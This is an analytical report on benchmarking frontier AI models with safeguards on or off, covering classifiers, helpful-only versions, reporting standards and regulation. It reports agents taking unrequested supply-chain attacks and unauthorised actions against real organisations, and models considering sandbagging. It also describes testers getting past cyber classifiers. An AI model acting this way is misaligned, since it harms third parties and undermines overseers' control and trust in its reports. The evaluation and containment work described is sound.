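| Helpful-only model | Most trained refusals | Classifiers, unless the developer also exempts the tester, and everything in the harness |
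| Scaffold without approval prompts | Approval prompts and the product's built-in instructions | Classifiers, trained refusals and the evaluator's own sandbox |

Evaluators can combine these methods, so "safeguards off" can mean several different things. A model without classifiers can still respond safely to most harmful requests because of its training. For the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sent both models harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Mythos 5, with no safeguards beyond its training, responded harmlessly to 97.09% of them, and Fable 5, with its classifiers on, to 96.94%. Training accounted for almost all of the safe responses. The difference between the models was within the margin of error, so Fable 5's extra classifiers, which cover only a few subjects, had no measurable effect on this broad set of requests.

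### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a controlled pair

Anthropic uses the same underlying model for both, so comparing them comes close to changing only one layer. Most benchmarks in the system card have a score for only one of the two, but five have comparable scores for both.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Difference | Opus 4.8 | Published fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | −0.5 points | 88.6% | None |
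| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | −0.3 | 69.2% | None |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | −3.7 | 82.7% | 20.9% of trials |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 | 83.4% | None |
| Toolathlon (using office and business software) | 61.7% | 61.7% | 0 | 59.9% | None |

The SWE-bench Pro result suggests that the classifiers rarely intervened on ordinary programming tasks. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, scores 11 points below Mythos 5 on that benchmark, so frequent fallbacks would probably have lowered Fable 5's score by more than 0.3 points. The ties on OSWorld-Verified and Toolathlon are much weaker evidence, because Opus 4.8 scores within two points of Mythos 5 on both.

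The effect is largest on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic ran each model five times on the 89 tasks, for 445 trials per model, using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The classifiers intervened in about 93 of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 took over from there. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did equally well on the other trials, the whole gap between their scores comes from those 93. Mythos 5's pass rate on that part of the benchmark would then be about 18 percentage points higher than that of the runs that switched to Opus 4.8.

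The 3.7-point gap is surprisingly large, given that Opus 4.8 is only 5.3 points behind Mythos 5 on the full benchmark. The classifiers may have flagged the tasks where Mythos 5 has the biggest advantage, or switching models partway through may have hurt the runs. Chance could also explain much of the gap, which would have a standard error of about 2.3 points if the trials were independent. GPT-5.5 scored 81% in the same scaffold when the leaderboard's maintainer tested it and 83% when Anthropic did, so a difference of a few points between two tests is not unusual.

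The 3.7 points also combine the effects of the classifiers and the fallback. A developer who has not set up a fallback would lose far more. In Vals AI's later test of Fable 5.1, about 70% of the fallback runs passed. If Fable 5's 93 fallback trials passed at the same rate, counting them all as failures would lower its score to about 70%, which is 18 points below Mythos 5.

Anthropic gives no ProgramBench score for Fable 5, whose cyber classifiers block the benchmark's core task. Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how many sessions it had for each program. That is about 5 points more than Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback would score roughly 5 points lower than Mythos 5.

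Some of the system card's scores for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 come from different tests, so they cannot be compared to measure the effect of removing safeguards. On OfficeQA Pro, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% in Anthropic's test with extracted text, while Fable 5 scored 57.9% in Databricks' test with page images. The Mythos 5 run also had classifiers on, so turning them off cannot explain the gap. On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 16.9% on the public tasks and Fable 5 scored 13.3% on a private set.

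Anthropic reports that Fable 5 did worse on LAB-Bench FigQA because its classifiers flagged images from biology papers, but gives no score for Fable 5. For GPQA, Anthropic gives only a Mythos 5 score, 94.1%. That fits the earlier estimate that Fable 5 got about 94% of its unblocked GPQA questions right.

### What the cyber classifiers take away

Anthropic also leaves Fable 5 out of its cyber results because the classifiers intervened consistently in every cyber capability test. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward turning a known software flaw into a working attack, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on this kind of work. The next table uses Opus 4.8's scores in place of Fable 5's.

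| Benchmark | What the percentage measures | Mythos 5, classifiers off | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |
| ExploitBench | Average share of the steps towards a full exploit | 78% | 40% | 38 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs in which the model caused at least a memory-safety crash | 80.0% | 61.5% | 18.5 |
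| CyberGym | Known flaws that the model reproduced on one try | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 |

The same classifiers could therefore lower a score by 6 points or by 80, depending on how far the model outscores its fallback. The average drop across these tests would be a poor estimate of the drop on any one of them.

Using Opus 4.8's scores is also less exact than Anthropic's conclusion suggests. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged a run after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300. Opus 4.8 could build on whatever Fable 5 had visibly done by then, so the two models together might do better than Opus 4.8 alone. But Anthropic measured all the ExploitBench scores with safeguards off, and the Opus 4.8 that customers use has cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could get worse results than the scores in the table.

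### Which safeguards were off in each test

The name Mythos 5 does not settle which safeguards were active. Anthropic considers the model capable of significantly helping people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore protects the model with real-time classifiers and controls who gets an exemption. The system card describes several different arrangements:

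| Test | Version tested | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Mythos 5 | Classifiers off, trained refusals still there |
| Known biological weapons (automated), expert red-teaming and uplift trials | An earlier helpful-only snapshot | Most trained refusals removed |
| Novel biological design (automated) and a crop-disease exercise | Final Mythos 5 | Trained refusals still there |
| OfficeQA, Anthropic's own test | Mythos 5 | Classifiers on |
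| Benchmarks that list Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Classifiers on, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback |

For most other benchmarks that list Mythos 5, the system card has only a general statement that "Mythos 5" means the model without safeguards. OfficeQA is an exception, which Anthropic mentions only in that test's description. Anyone comparing a Mythos 5 score with another model's should check the benchmark's description first.

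Customers' exemptions are also divided by subject. According to Vellum, Mythos 5.1, the September 2026 successor, has one verification programme for cybersecurity access and another for life sciences access. An organisation verified only for cybersecurity might still have its biology requests blocked, and its scores would then mix results with and without safeguards.

### How developers use helpful-only models

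Anthropic ran the riskiest chemical and biological tests on an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5 (a copy saved during training) in helpful-only form, because the ordinary model was likely to refuse some of the work.

Refusals would be especially damaging in an uplift trial, which measures how much the model improves people's work. In the chemical trial, seven PhD chemists had access to the model and three had only the internet. If the model had refused to help, the two groups might have produced similar plans, and the model would have appeared to add little. The same problem affects red-teaming, where experts try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how useful it is. Outside specialists from Deloitte took part in the biological red-teaming.

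When refusals are unlikely to affect the results, Anthropic tests the final model instead. One exercise paired biologists with AI specialists and asked each team to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The final model could help because this is legitimate research. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Six teams provide only limited evidence, but the result applies to the final model, and Anthropic treats it as one of its strongest signs of advanced biological capability.

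Anthropic turned off the classifiers for the cyber tests but did not switch to a helpful-only version of the model, so trained refusals could in principle have lowered the scores. To check, it used another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, including 500 from cyber tasks, for refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Researchers then examined the nine transcripts that scored highest for these or other concerning behaviours. As Anthropic describes them, none of the nine involved a refusal on a cyber task.

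Helpful-only models can also be used to test safeguards by attacking them. Anthropic built an automated red-teamer from a helpful-only Claude Opus 4.7 and had it try to get models with their usual safeguards to complete short cyber tasks. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. An ordinary model might have refused to carry out the attacks, which would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

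### Whether a helpful-only model is a fair substitute

The main objection to helpful-only tests is that they measure weights nobody else will use. The extra training could damage a skill, as it may have done in the modified Llama model that struggled to operate its tools. It could also restore skills that safety training had weakened. If the test uses an earlier snapshot, the model may also lack improvements from later training.

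Anthropic says it did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, but it expects their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. It also ran about 1,450 automated investigations of each version's behaviour. Like Mythos 5, the helpful-only version very rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. The two differed most in their apparent wellbeing and in how well their actions matched their stated views. The helpful-only version sometimes said that an AI should not help with a request and then helped anyway.

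The investigations measured the model's behaviour rather than its skill, so they are useful evidence that the extra training did not give it new goals but weak evidence about its scientific ability. Running both versions on difficult biology tasks that neither refuses would test that ability better. Anthropic already had suitable tasks in its automated tests of novel biological design, but it ran only the final model on them.

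The comparison could have helped explain one result. The helpful-only snapshot scored 0.77 on a long virology task, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and below the older Opus 4.7's 0.82. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps in the grading scheme, and it does not consider the model less capable. That may be right, but the earlier snapshot or the helpful-only training could also have contributed. The score did not affect the choice of protections, because Anthropic was already applying the stricter ones.

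The extra training may not remove every refusal either. The researchers examined nine transcripts from a sample of 1,700, and eight of them came from the helpful-only model. In six of those eight, the model considered refusing but decided to do the work. In the other two, its reasoning mentioned holding back on the most harmful part of the task. Anthropic does not think this made the results materially worse, and eight cases are less than 0.5% of the sample. Still, a poor score from a helpful-only model does not completely rule out reluctance as the cause.

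Anthropic's strongest reply is that its conclusions do not depend only on the helpful-only version, since several of its most important biological results came from the final model. For the other tests, the developer has to choose between the helpful-only version, which differs slightly from the final model, and the final model itself, which may refuse the task. The helpful-only version is usually better for estimating the worst case, provided that the developer also measures how its abilities differ from the released model's.

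### Who gets this access

Developers do most of this testing themselves. Under Anthropic's compliance framework, some outside evaluators also get versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. UK AISI was one of these evaluators for Mythos 5. It tested the cyber capabilities of early snapshots, so its results also come from slightly different weights. It found that Mythos 5 took over a simulated company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts, the same number as Mythos Preview.

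METR tested Mythos 5's ability to do AI research and concluded that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. It said that a more confident judgement would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Outside evaluators therefore need more than access to a less restricted model.

Private companies also test models with developers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in its tests with OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 security challenges and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Other contractors test the safeguards rather than the model's full ability, so they need the classifiers on. Several companies Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5's protections mostly worked on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards added, so even a contracted tester may not get the model that customers will use.

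Scores without safeguards are relevant to the public product partly because attackers may get past its safeguards. UK AISI's testers found a way past Fable 5's cyber classifiers for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a harmful task, but not reliably through a whole one. The Mythos 5 scores give an idea of what an attacker could gain by bypassing the safeguards completely.

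Most outside testers, including those whose Fable 5 results appear in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, have access only to the public service. They can test the product but cannot repeat Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5. Readers have to rely on Anthropic, or on a few evaluators it has chosen, for scores without the classifiers.

### What UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra can show

In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) says the institute used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The attacks, which nobody had asked for, happened in 29.2% of Astra's runs and 6.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

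The result is good evidence that, with no classifier to stop it, the pre-release model could carry out such an attack and would sometimes do so without being asked. But the simulation's 29.2% rate cannot show how often the released product would do the same, because OpenAI's classifiers might block the attack partway through, the final model may differ from the pre-release one, and most customers do not give their agents hacking challenges.

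Tests in other settings can give the opposite result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a separate simulation in which monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra could easily behave better than Sol on everyday tasks and worse on difficult security ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

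Testing Astra again with the classifiers on would show how many of the attacks they stop. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra have to protect against unauthorised actions by the model as well as against malicious users, but a classifier that mainly looks for harmful requests could miss an attack that no user requested.

### Containment has to replace what was removed

Classifiers and approval prompts lower scores, but they also limit what an agent can do to other people during a test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test that the institute ran in July 2026 with open internet access and the developers' classifiers switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence that they had caused real harm.

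Mythos 5 was involved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These figures are not reliable estimates of how often either model would behave this way, because many of the actions belonged to one connected series. UK AISI had also removed two protections at once, so the incident does not show whether the classifiers alone would have prevented it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their sandbox.

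The activity began on 25 July. UK AISI's security team noticed it on the morning of 28 July and contained it within about an hour. The team had relied on general security monitoring and had nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* says a private security tester reported a similar problem, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed their own incidents. Other evaluators who remove classifiers should plan for the same risk.

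UK AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber tests, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run. OpenAI has taken similar steps for Astra, including isolated test environments and restricted network and tool access, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements.

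Like any sandbox, these controls can lower scores. UK AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed. An evaluator can avoid much of this loss by installing the tools beforehand, providing local copies of common software sites and simulating any outside services the task needs. UK AISI also plans to check more carefully that its tasks can be solved as intended, because a faulty prompt in some of the July runs led agents to treat the task as having no legitimate solution.

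If a monitor stops an agent for trying to reach a real system, the evaluator should record that run as an intervention, just as they would if a refusal classifier had stopped it.

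## Which score to report: safeguards on, off or both

A developer that tests a model with its safeguards both on and off still has to decide which scores to publish. Some people want the score with safeguards off, some want the score that users would get, and some want both. Anthropic chooses test by test. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters mostly want to use the score for different things.

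### The case for safeguards off

Safeguards can fail, and a score with safeguards on does not show how much harm a failure would allow. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes safeguards against misuse as "often brittle" and notes that a model trained to decline a harmful request will often comply if someone rewords it. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute says that finding dangerous capabilities requires testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for testing a version of the model with a negligible rate of safety refusals.

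In the extreme case, someone steals a model's weights and can then run them without the provider's classifiers and retrain the model to refuse less. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe such states are currently prioritising this.

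Scores measured with safeguards off also stay valid when a provider retunes its classifiers. Mercor's software engineering score for Fable 5 fell by 10.7 points after Anthropic added a stricter classifier, and a score measured without classifiers would not have changed.

These are good reasons to remove safeguards when assessing risk, but which ones to remove depends on the attacker, so a single "safeguards-off" score cannot represent every attacker. A stranger with ordinary API access can avoid a product's approval prompts but still faces the classifiers. Someone with a reliable jailbreak (a way of tricking the safeguards) gets past the classifiers and perhaps the trained refusals too. Someone who has stolen the model faces none of these safeguards, so a helpful-only model is the closest match.

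A score with safeguards off also doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to succeed, and it can exaggerate the danger. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that a cheap benchmark may suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests do not confirm. A high score with safeguards off is therefore a reason to investigate further rather than an estimate of harm.

### The case for safeguards on

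A company buying an agent will use it with the safeguards in place. Davidovich and colleagues kept Fable 5's default fallback in their tests because "the gated route is what an organization deploys". If the classifiers regularly interrupt a company's work, a score measured without them overstates how well the agent will perform for that company.

But a score with safeguards on depends heavily on whose settings the evaluator uses. Davidovich and colleagues say a company can only choose a model properly under its own security policy, yet they also want benchmarks to report results in a common restricted environment. A company whose policy differs from the common one could find that a different model works best.

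A company could still follow both recommendations by using the common scores to draw up a shortlist and then rerunning the shortlisted models under its own policy. At the costs Davidovich and colleagues published for their strict policy, three passes through the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks would cost about $46 for GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex and $370 for Grok 4.5 in Grok Build. The staff time needed to check which tasks remain possible under the company's policy would probably cost more than that.

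Scores with safeguards on also go out of date. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* calls them "a moving target", since Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time. This gives buyers a reason to test again before signing a contract, but it doesn't make the unprotected model's score more relevant to their work.

A score with safeguards on can be badly misleading for judging danger. With safeguards on, Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8 on hacking tests because Opus 4.8 takes over, so a reader who saw only that result couldn't tell how capable the underlying model is.

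### Two meanings of reporting both

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that developers should test dangerous capabilities before adding safeguards and then test whether the safeguards work. They illustrated this with four models that are now old. To measure knowledge, they used WMDP-Chem, a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. They then turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make and counted how often each model complied.

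| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Neither column is enough by itself. GPT-4o and o1 score about the same on chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complies with many more dangerous requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 both refuse most dangerous requests, but a safeguard failure would matter more for o1. Bowen and colleagues conclude that o1 looks safe enough to offer through an API as long as OpenAI protects its weights. They acknowledge that their cut-offs for high knowledge (60%) and high compliance (20%) are arbitrary, so the table is better evidence for the method than for any conclusion about a particular model.

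They had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used WMDP-Chem as a substitute, since its questions were mild enough not to trigger the filters. That approach would work poorly on Fable 5, whose classifiers intervened on more than a third of the ordinary science questions in GPQA. Outside researchers now depend more on developers for this kind of measurement than they did in 2025.

Vals AI scored Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with and without fallback answers, keeping the classifiers on in both cases. The results show customers how much fallback answers change the score, but they only set bounds on each model's own score.

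The two approaches also measure different effects of a safeguard. Bowen and colleagues count how often a model helps with dangerous requests, where lower is better, while Vals AI measures how much of a benchmark gets done, where higher is better. A classifier that blocked every request would prevent all help with dangerous requests but also reduce the benchmark score to zero. Anyone judging whether a safeguard is worth having needs both measurements and the model's score with the safeguard off.

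### Choosing test by test

According to its June 2026 system card, Anthropic chooses "depending on context" whether to test Mythos 5, "reflecting the model's underlying capabilities", or Fable 5, "matching the general access user experience". This requires fewer runs than testing both every time, and each test can use the configuration that suits its purpose.

The rule works only if the labels are right. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures for the FrontierCode, CursorBench and AutomationBench benchmarks. Readers of the first version could have mistaken the results a customer would get for those of the less restricted model. The error was probably harmless on tests where the classifiers rarely intervene, but the same mistake on a hacking benchmark could have been serious.

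Readers who see only one score also have to trust the developer's choice of configuration, because they can't tell how much it affected the result. A company could publish the higher score when advertising its model's skill and the lower one when discussing danger. Anthropic did not do this for hacking, where it published the much higher scores Mythos 5 got without the classifiers.

A developer can therefore reasonably choose which score to report based on context if the classifiers rarely intervene, as long as it publishes the intervention rate as evidence. If the classifiers intervene often, the developer should publish both scores, because the missing one could easily change a reader's conclusion.

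### Access, publication risks and changing settings

Most outside evaluators cannot switch off a provider's classifiers, so requiring everyone to report both scores would exclude these evaluators. They can still publish the score they have, count the interventions and calculate bounds on the score with safeguards off. A developer that can run both versions should report both scores.

Publishing a dangerous-capability score could conceivably help attackers decide which model to steal or jailbreak. But a percentage gives them very little practical help, much less than a transcript showing how the model completed the attack. Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers at least disclose whether a model has crossed a preset danger threshold, and consider publishing raw scores. They also want government institutes to have secure access to models without safeguards. The institutes could then check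 results that the public sees only in summary.

Because safeguard settings can change, it is better to publish a score with its test date than to withhold it. An evaluator can also rerun a small, fixed set of tasks every month and compare how often the safeguards intervene. The entire benchmark would then need repeating only when that rate changes sharply.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed text on this question. Its safety chapter applies to developers whose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Code calls systemic risk. It lists four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Georgetown University's CSET describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Code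 states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

For companies that sign, the text says what they "will" do:

| Part of the Code | Operative words | What the signatory has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.2 | "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" | Get the model's best performance, at least matching what relevant misuse actors could get |
| Appendix 3.2 | "match the expected use context" | Test with scaffolds and tools like those the model's users will have |
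| Appendix 3.3 | "including under adversarial pressure" | Test whether the safeguards work when someone attacks them |
| Appendix 3.4 | "model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates" | Pay for engineers to find and fix such refusals |
| Measure 3.5 | "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented" | Give some outside evaluators free access to this version, such as a helpful-only model |
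| Measure 7.3 | "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited" | Compare the risks in these two conditions in a report to the EU's AI Office |

The Code therefore comes closest to requiring both scores, but only for systemic risks. These provisions do not require a developer that publishes an ordinary coding score to say whether the approval prompts were on.

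Even for dangerous capabilities, Measure 7.3 requires a comparison of risks, not two benchmark scores. The Code allows developers to express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so a developer could probably satisfy this part of the measure with a written judgement. But another part requires developers to explain how scores compare across model versions and test settings.

During development, signatories can run lighter tests that do not have to meet these standards. They also do not have to give outside evaluators access to a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

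The AI Office gets the full report, but the public may see much less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers publish high-level summaries when needed to reduce risks. Outside evaluators who use the access in Measure 3.5 can publish more freely. A developer can delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

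Developers' reporting varied widely in the Code's first months. In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about one recent model each. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI said it had used such versions of GPT-5 where relevant but did not specify which tests. Google DeepMind described its scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no helpful-only version listed. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, though these companies may have done this work without reporting it. All eight models are now old.

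A company's own policy can also become enforceable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A promise to test a version that rarely refuses could therefore be legally binding in California, though they say it is unclear what would count as a violation. They also found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leave very little to enforce.

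### What NIST and the international network advise

American guidance on testing is voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST announced draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Its AI testing centre, CAISI, wrote the draft for people testing language models and agents. In August 2026, NIST released another draft for comment, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which is meant to cover many kinds of AI application.

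NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, built on the January draft. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US and UK. Its advice in *Best Practice* (2026) depends on the purpose of the test. Outside evaluators who want to find a model's upper limit "may need to adjust prompts across successive runs to reduce refusals", and should record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. For a test meant to predict everyday performance, the network advises conditions close to real use.

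Unlike turning a classifier off, rewording a biology question until the classifier lets it through may make the question easier or change what it tests. The network advises keeping a record of each change, which helps readers judge whether this happened.

NAAIMES also says that evaluators should always grade every model the same way, but can vary the prompts and settings used to produce answers if the aim is to find out what each model can do. For safeguards, this would mean applying the same grading rule to blocked tasks across a whole leaderboard.

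The network's document excludes agent tests and safeguard tests from its scope, so it does not settle how to report agent scores. For scaffolds and sandbox settings, it refers readers to the NIST draft and other work.

### Which score answers which question

| Reader | Question | Most useful score | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | How much of our work will this product finish? | Safeguards on, with the company's own permissions, network and fallback | Intervention rate on similar work |
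| Misuse assessor | What could a particular attacker do? | The safeguards that attacker could defeat, off | How hard those safeguards are to defeat |
| Forecaster | How fast are models improving? | The same layers off every time | A note of any change in method |
| Regulator | Is the model dangerous, and do the protections work? | Both | Results from someone independent of the developer |

A score with all safeguards removed is the least useful one for a buyer. It can still help a buyer that could apply for an exemption, such as a security firm deciding whether to join OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The gap between the scores with safeguards on and off then shows how much capability the exemption would add.

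For forecasters, keeping the same setting matters more than which setting they choose. Suppose a chart showed hacking scores for Claude Mythos Preview, measured without classifiers, followed by scores for Fable 5 with classifiers on. The line would probably fall because Opus 4.8 would be handling most of the tasks, even though the underlying model had improved modestly. But someone forecasting how many jobs agents will take over would be better off with scores measured with safeguards on, since employers will use the agents that way.

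Stelling and colleagues describe how regulators can use both kinds of result together. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model could be, and a key control indicator measures how well its protections work. If the risk indicator crosses a set level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding level. Evaluators can measure the risk indicator by testing the model with safeguards off, and the control indicator by attacking the finished product. A normal benchmark score with safeguards on is a poor substitute for either measurement because it mixes the model's ability with how often the classifiers intervened.

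### What the extra runs cost

Suppose an evaluator wants to test four layers: approval prompts, a sandbox, tool restrictions and refusal classifiers. Each can be on or off, which gives 16 configurations. With 89 tasks and three trials per task, each configuration takes 267 runs, so all 16 take 4,272 runs.

Smaller experiments are enough to answer some of the same questions. The costs below are based on what Davidovich and colleagues paid under their open policy, which was $13.28 per pass through the 89 tasks for GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex and $46.20 for Grok 4.5 in Grok Build. The last column is a rough estimate based on how much their results varied between repetitions.

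| Design | Configurations | Runs | Cost for Luna | Cost for Grok 4.5 | Standard error of one layer's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on and all off | 2 | 534 | $80 | $277 | Cannot separate layers |
| All on, all off and four single removals | 6 | 1,602 | $239 | $832 | About 1.5 points |
| All on, all off and every pair removed | 8 | 2,136 | $319 | $1,109 | About 0.75 |
| Every combination | 16 | 4,272 | $637 | $2,218 | About 0.5 |

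Restrictions raise these costs. If every run cost as much as a run under the strict policy, the full set would come to about $740 for Luna and $5,900 for Grok 4.5. A developer could still afford that, so cost is a weak objection to reporting both scores on a benchmark like this one. It is a much stronger objection for tests that take days per task or need human experts, and for leaderboards with dozens of models.

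The six-configuration design is the easiest to interpret because each single removal shows what happens when a user turns off one layer of the normal product. But it can miss the combined effect of layers that overlap. Suppose the score is 60% with everything on and 72% with everything off, but removing each of the four layers alone adds only 1, 2, 1 and 2 points. Those gains total 6 of the 12 points. The other 6 appear only when the evaluator removes several layers at once, perhaps because the sandbox and an approval rule both block the same downloads. Testing with both of those off would take another 267 runs.

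The larger designs are more precise because every run contributes to the estimate for every layer. With all 16 configurations, the evaluator compares 2,136 runs with a given layer on and 2,136 with it off. Matching that precision with single removals would take eight times as many runs per configuration, or 12,816 in total. But the larger designs average a layer's effect over combinations that few people use, such as no sandbox but strict tool restrictions.

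An evaluator who cannot turn off the classifiers can vary only the other three layers. Testing with every layer on, with those three off together, and with each of the three off separately takes five configurations and 1,335 runs. The score with all three off should not be labeled "all off", because the classifiers are still on.

Evaluators can also estimate the effect of classifiers alone with fewer runs. They run the benchmark with the classifiers on, then turn them off and repeat only the attempts in which they intervened. In Vals AI's Terminal-Bench test of Fable 5.1, this would have meant 23 extra runs instead of 267. The method works only if the classifiers leave the other attempts unchanged. The estimate can also be slightly inaccurate when a classifier reacts to the approach an agent happens to take, because the repeated attempt may take a different one. The method is unsuitable for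 built-in instructions or withheld tools, which can affect a run without leaving anything in the log.

### What a report should record

Most of the information a reader needs fits in a short table. The hypothetical example below covers 89 tasks with three attempts each.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact snapshot and any fallback model | Model A, 1 September snapshot; falls back to Model B |
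| Safeguards and date | Which layers were on, any special access, and when the runs took place | Classifiers and sandbox on, ordinary access, 5–7 October |
| Permission mode | The harness version, its mode and any added rules | Version 2.4; edits and tests allowed, other requests denied |
| Network and tools | Reachable sites, writable folders, privileges and available tools | Python package index only; project folder; no root; no web search |
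| Intervention rate | Attempts affected by each layer | Classifiers 21 of 267, sandbox 80, approvals 12 |
| Scoring rule | How blocked attempts count | 76% with fallback answers, 71% with classifier blocks as failures |
| Verification | Who could repeat the test | Anyone with an ordinary account |

The intervention rate is worth recording even when the evaluator publishes only one score. In this example, a reader could work out that the model would have scored between 71% and 79% with the classifiers off and the other layers unchanged, but would need the count of 21 to calculate the upper figure.

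A provider can change its classifiers without renaming the snapshot, so if the runs took several weeks, the evaluator should report the dates of the first and last runs and check whether the intervention rate changed between them.

For a score with safeguards off, the verification entry should name the organisations that had the access needed to check it. A result that only the developer could check is weaker evidence than one that an outside institute repeated, particularly if the institute could choose its own tasks and publish without the developer's approval.
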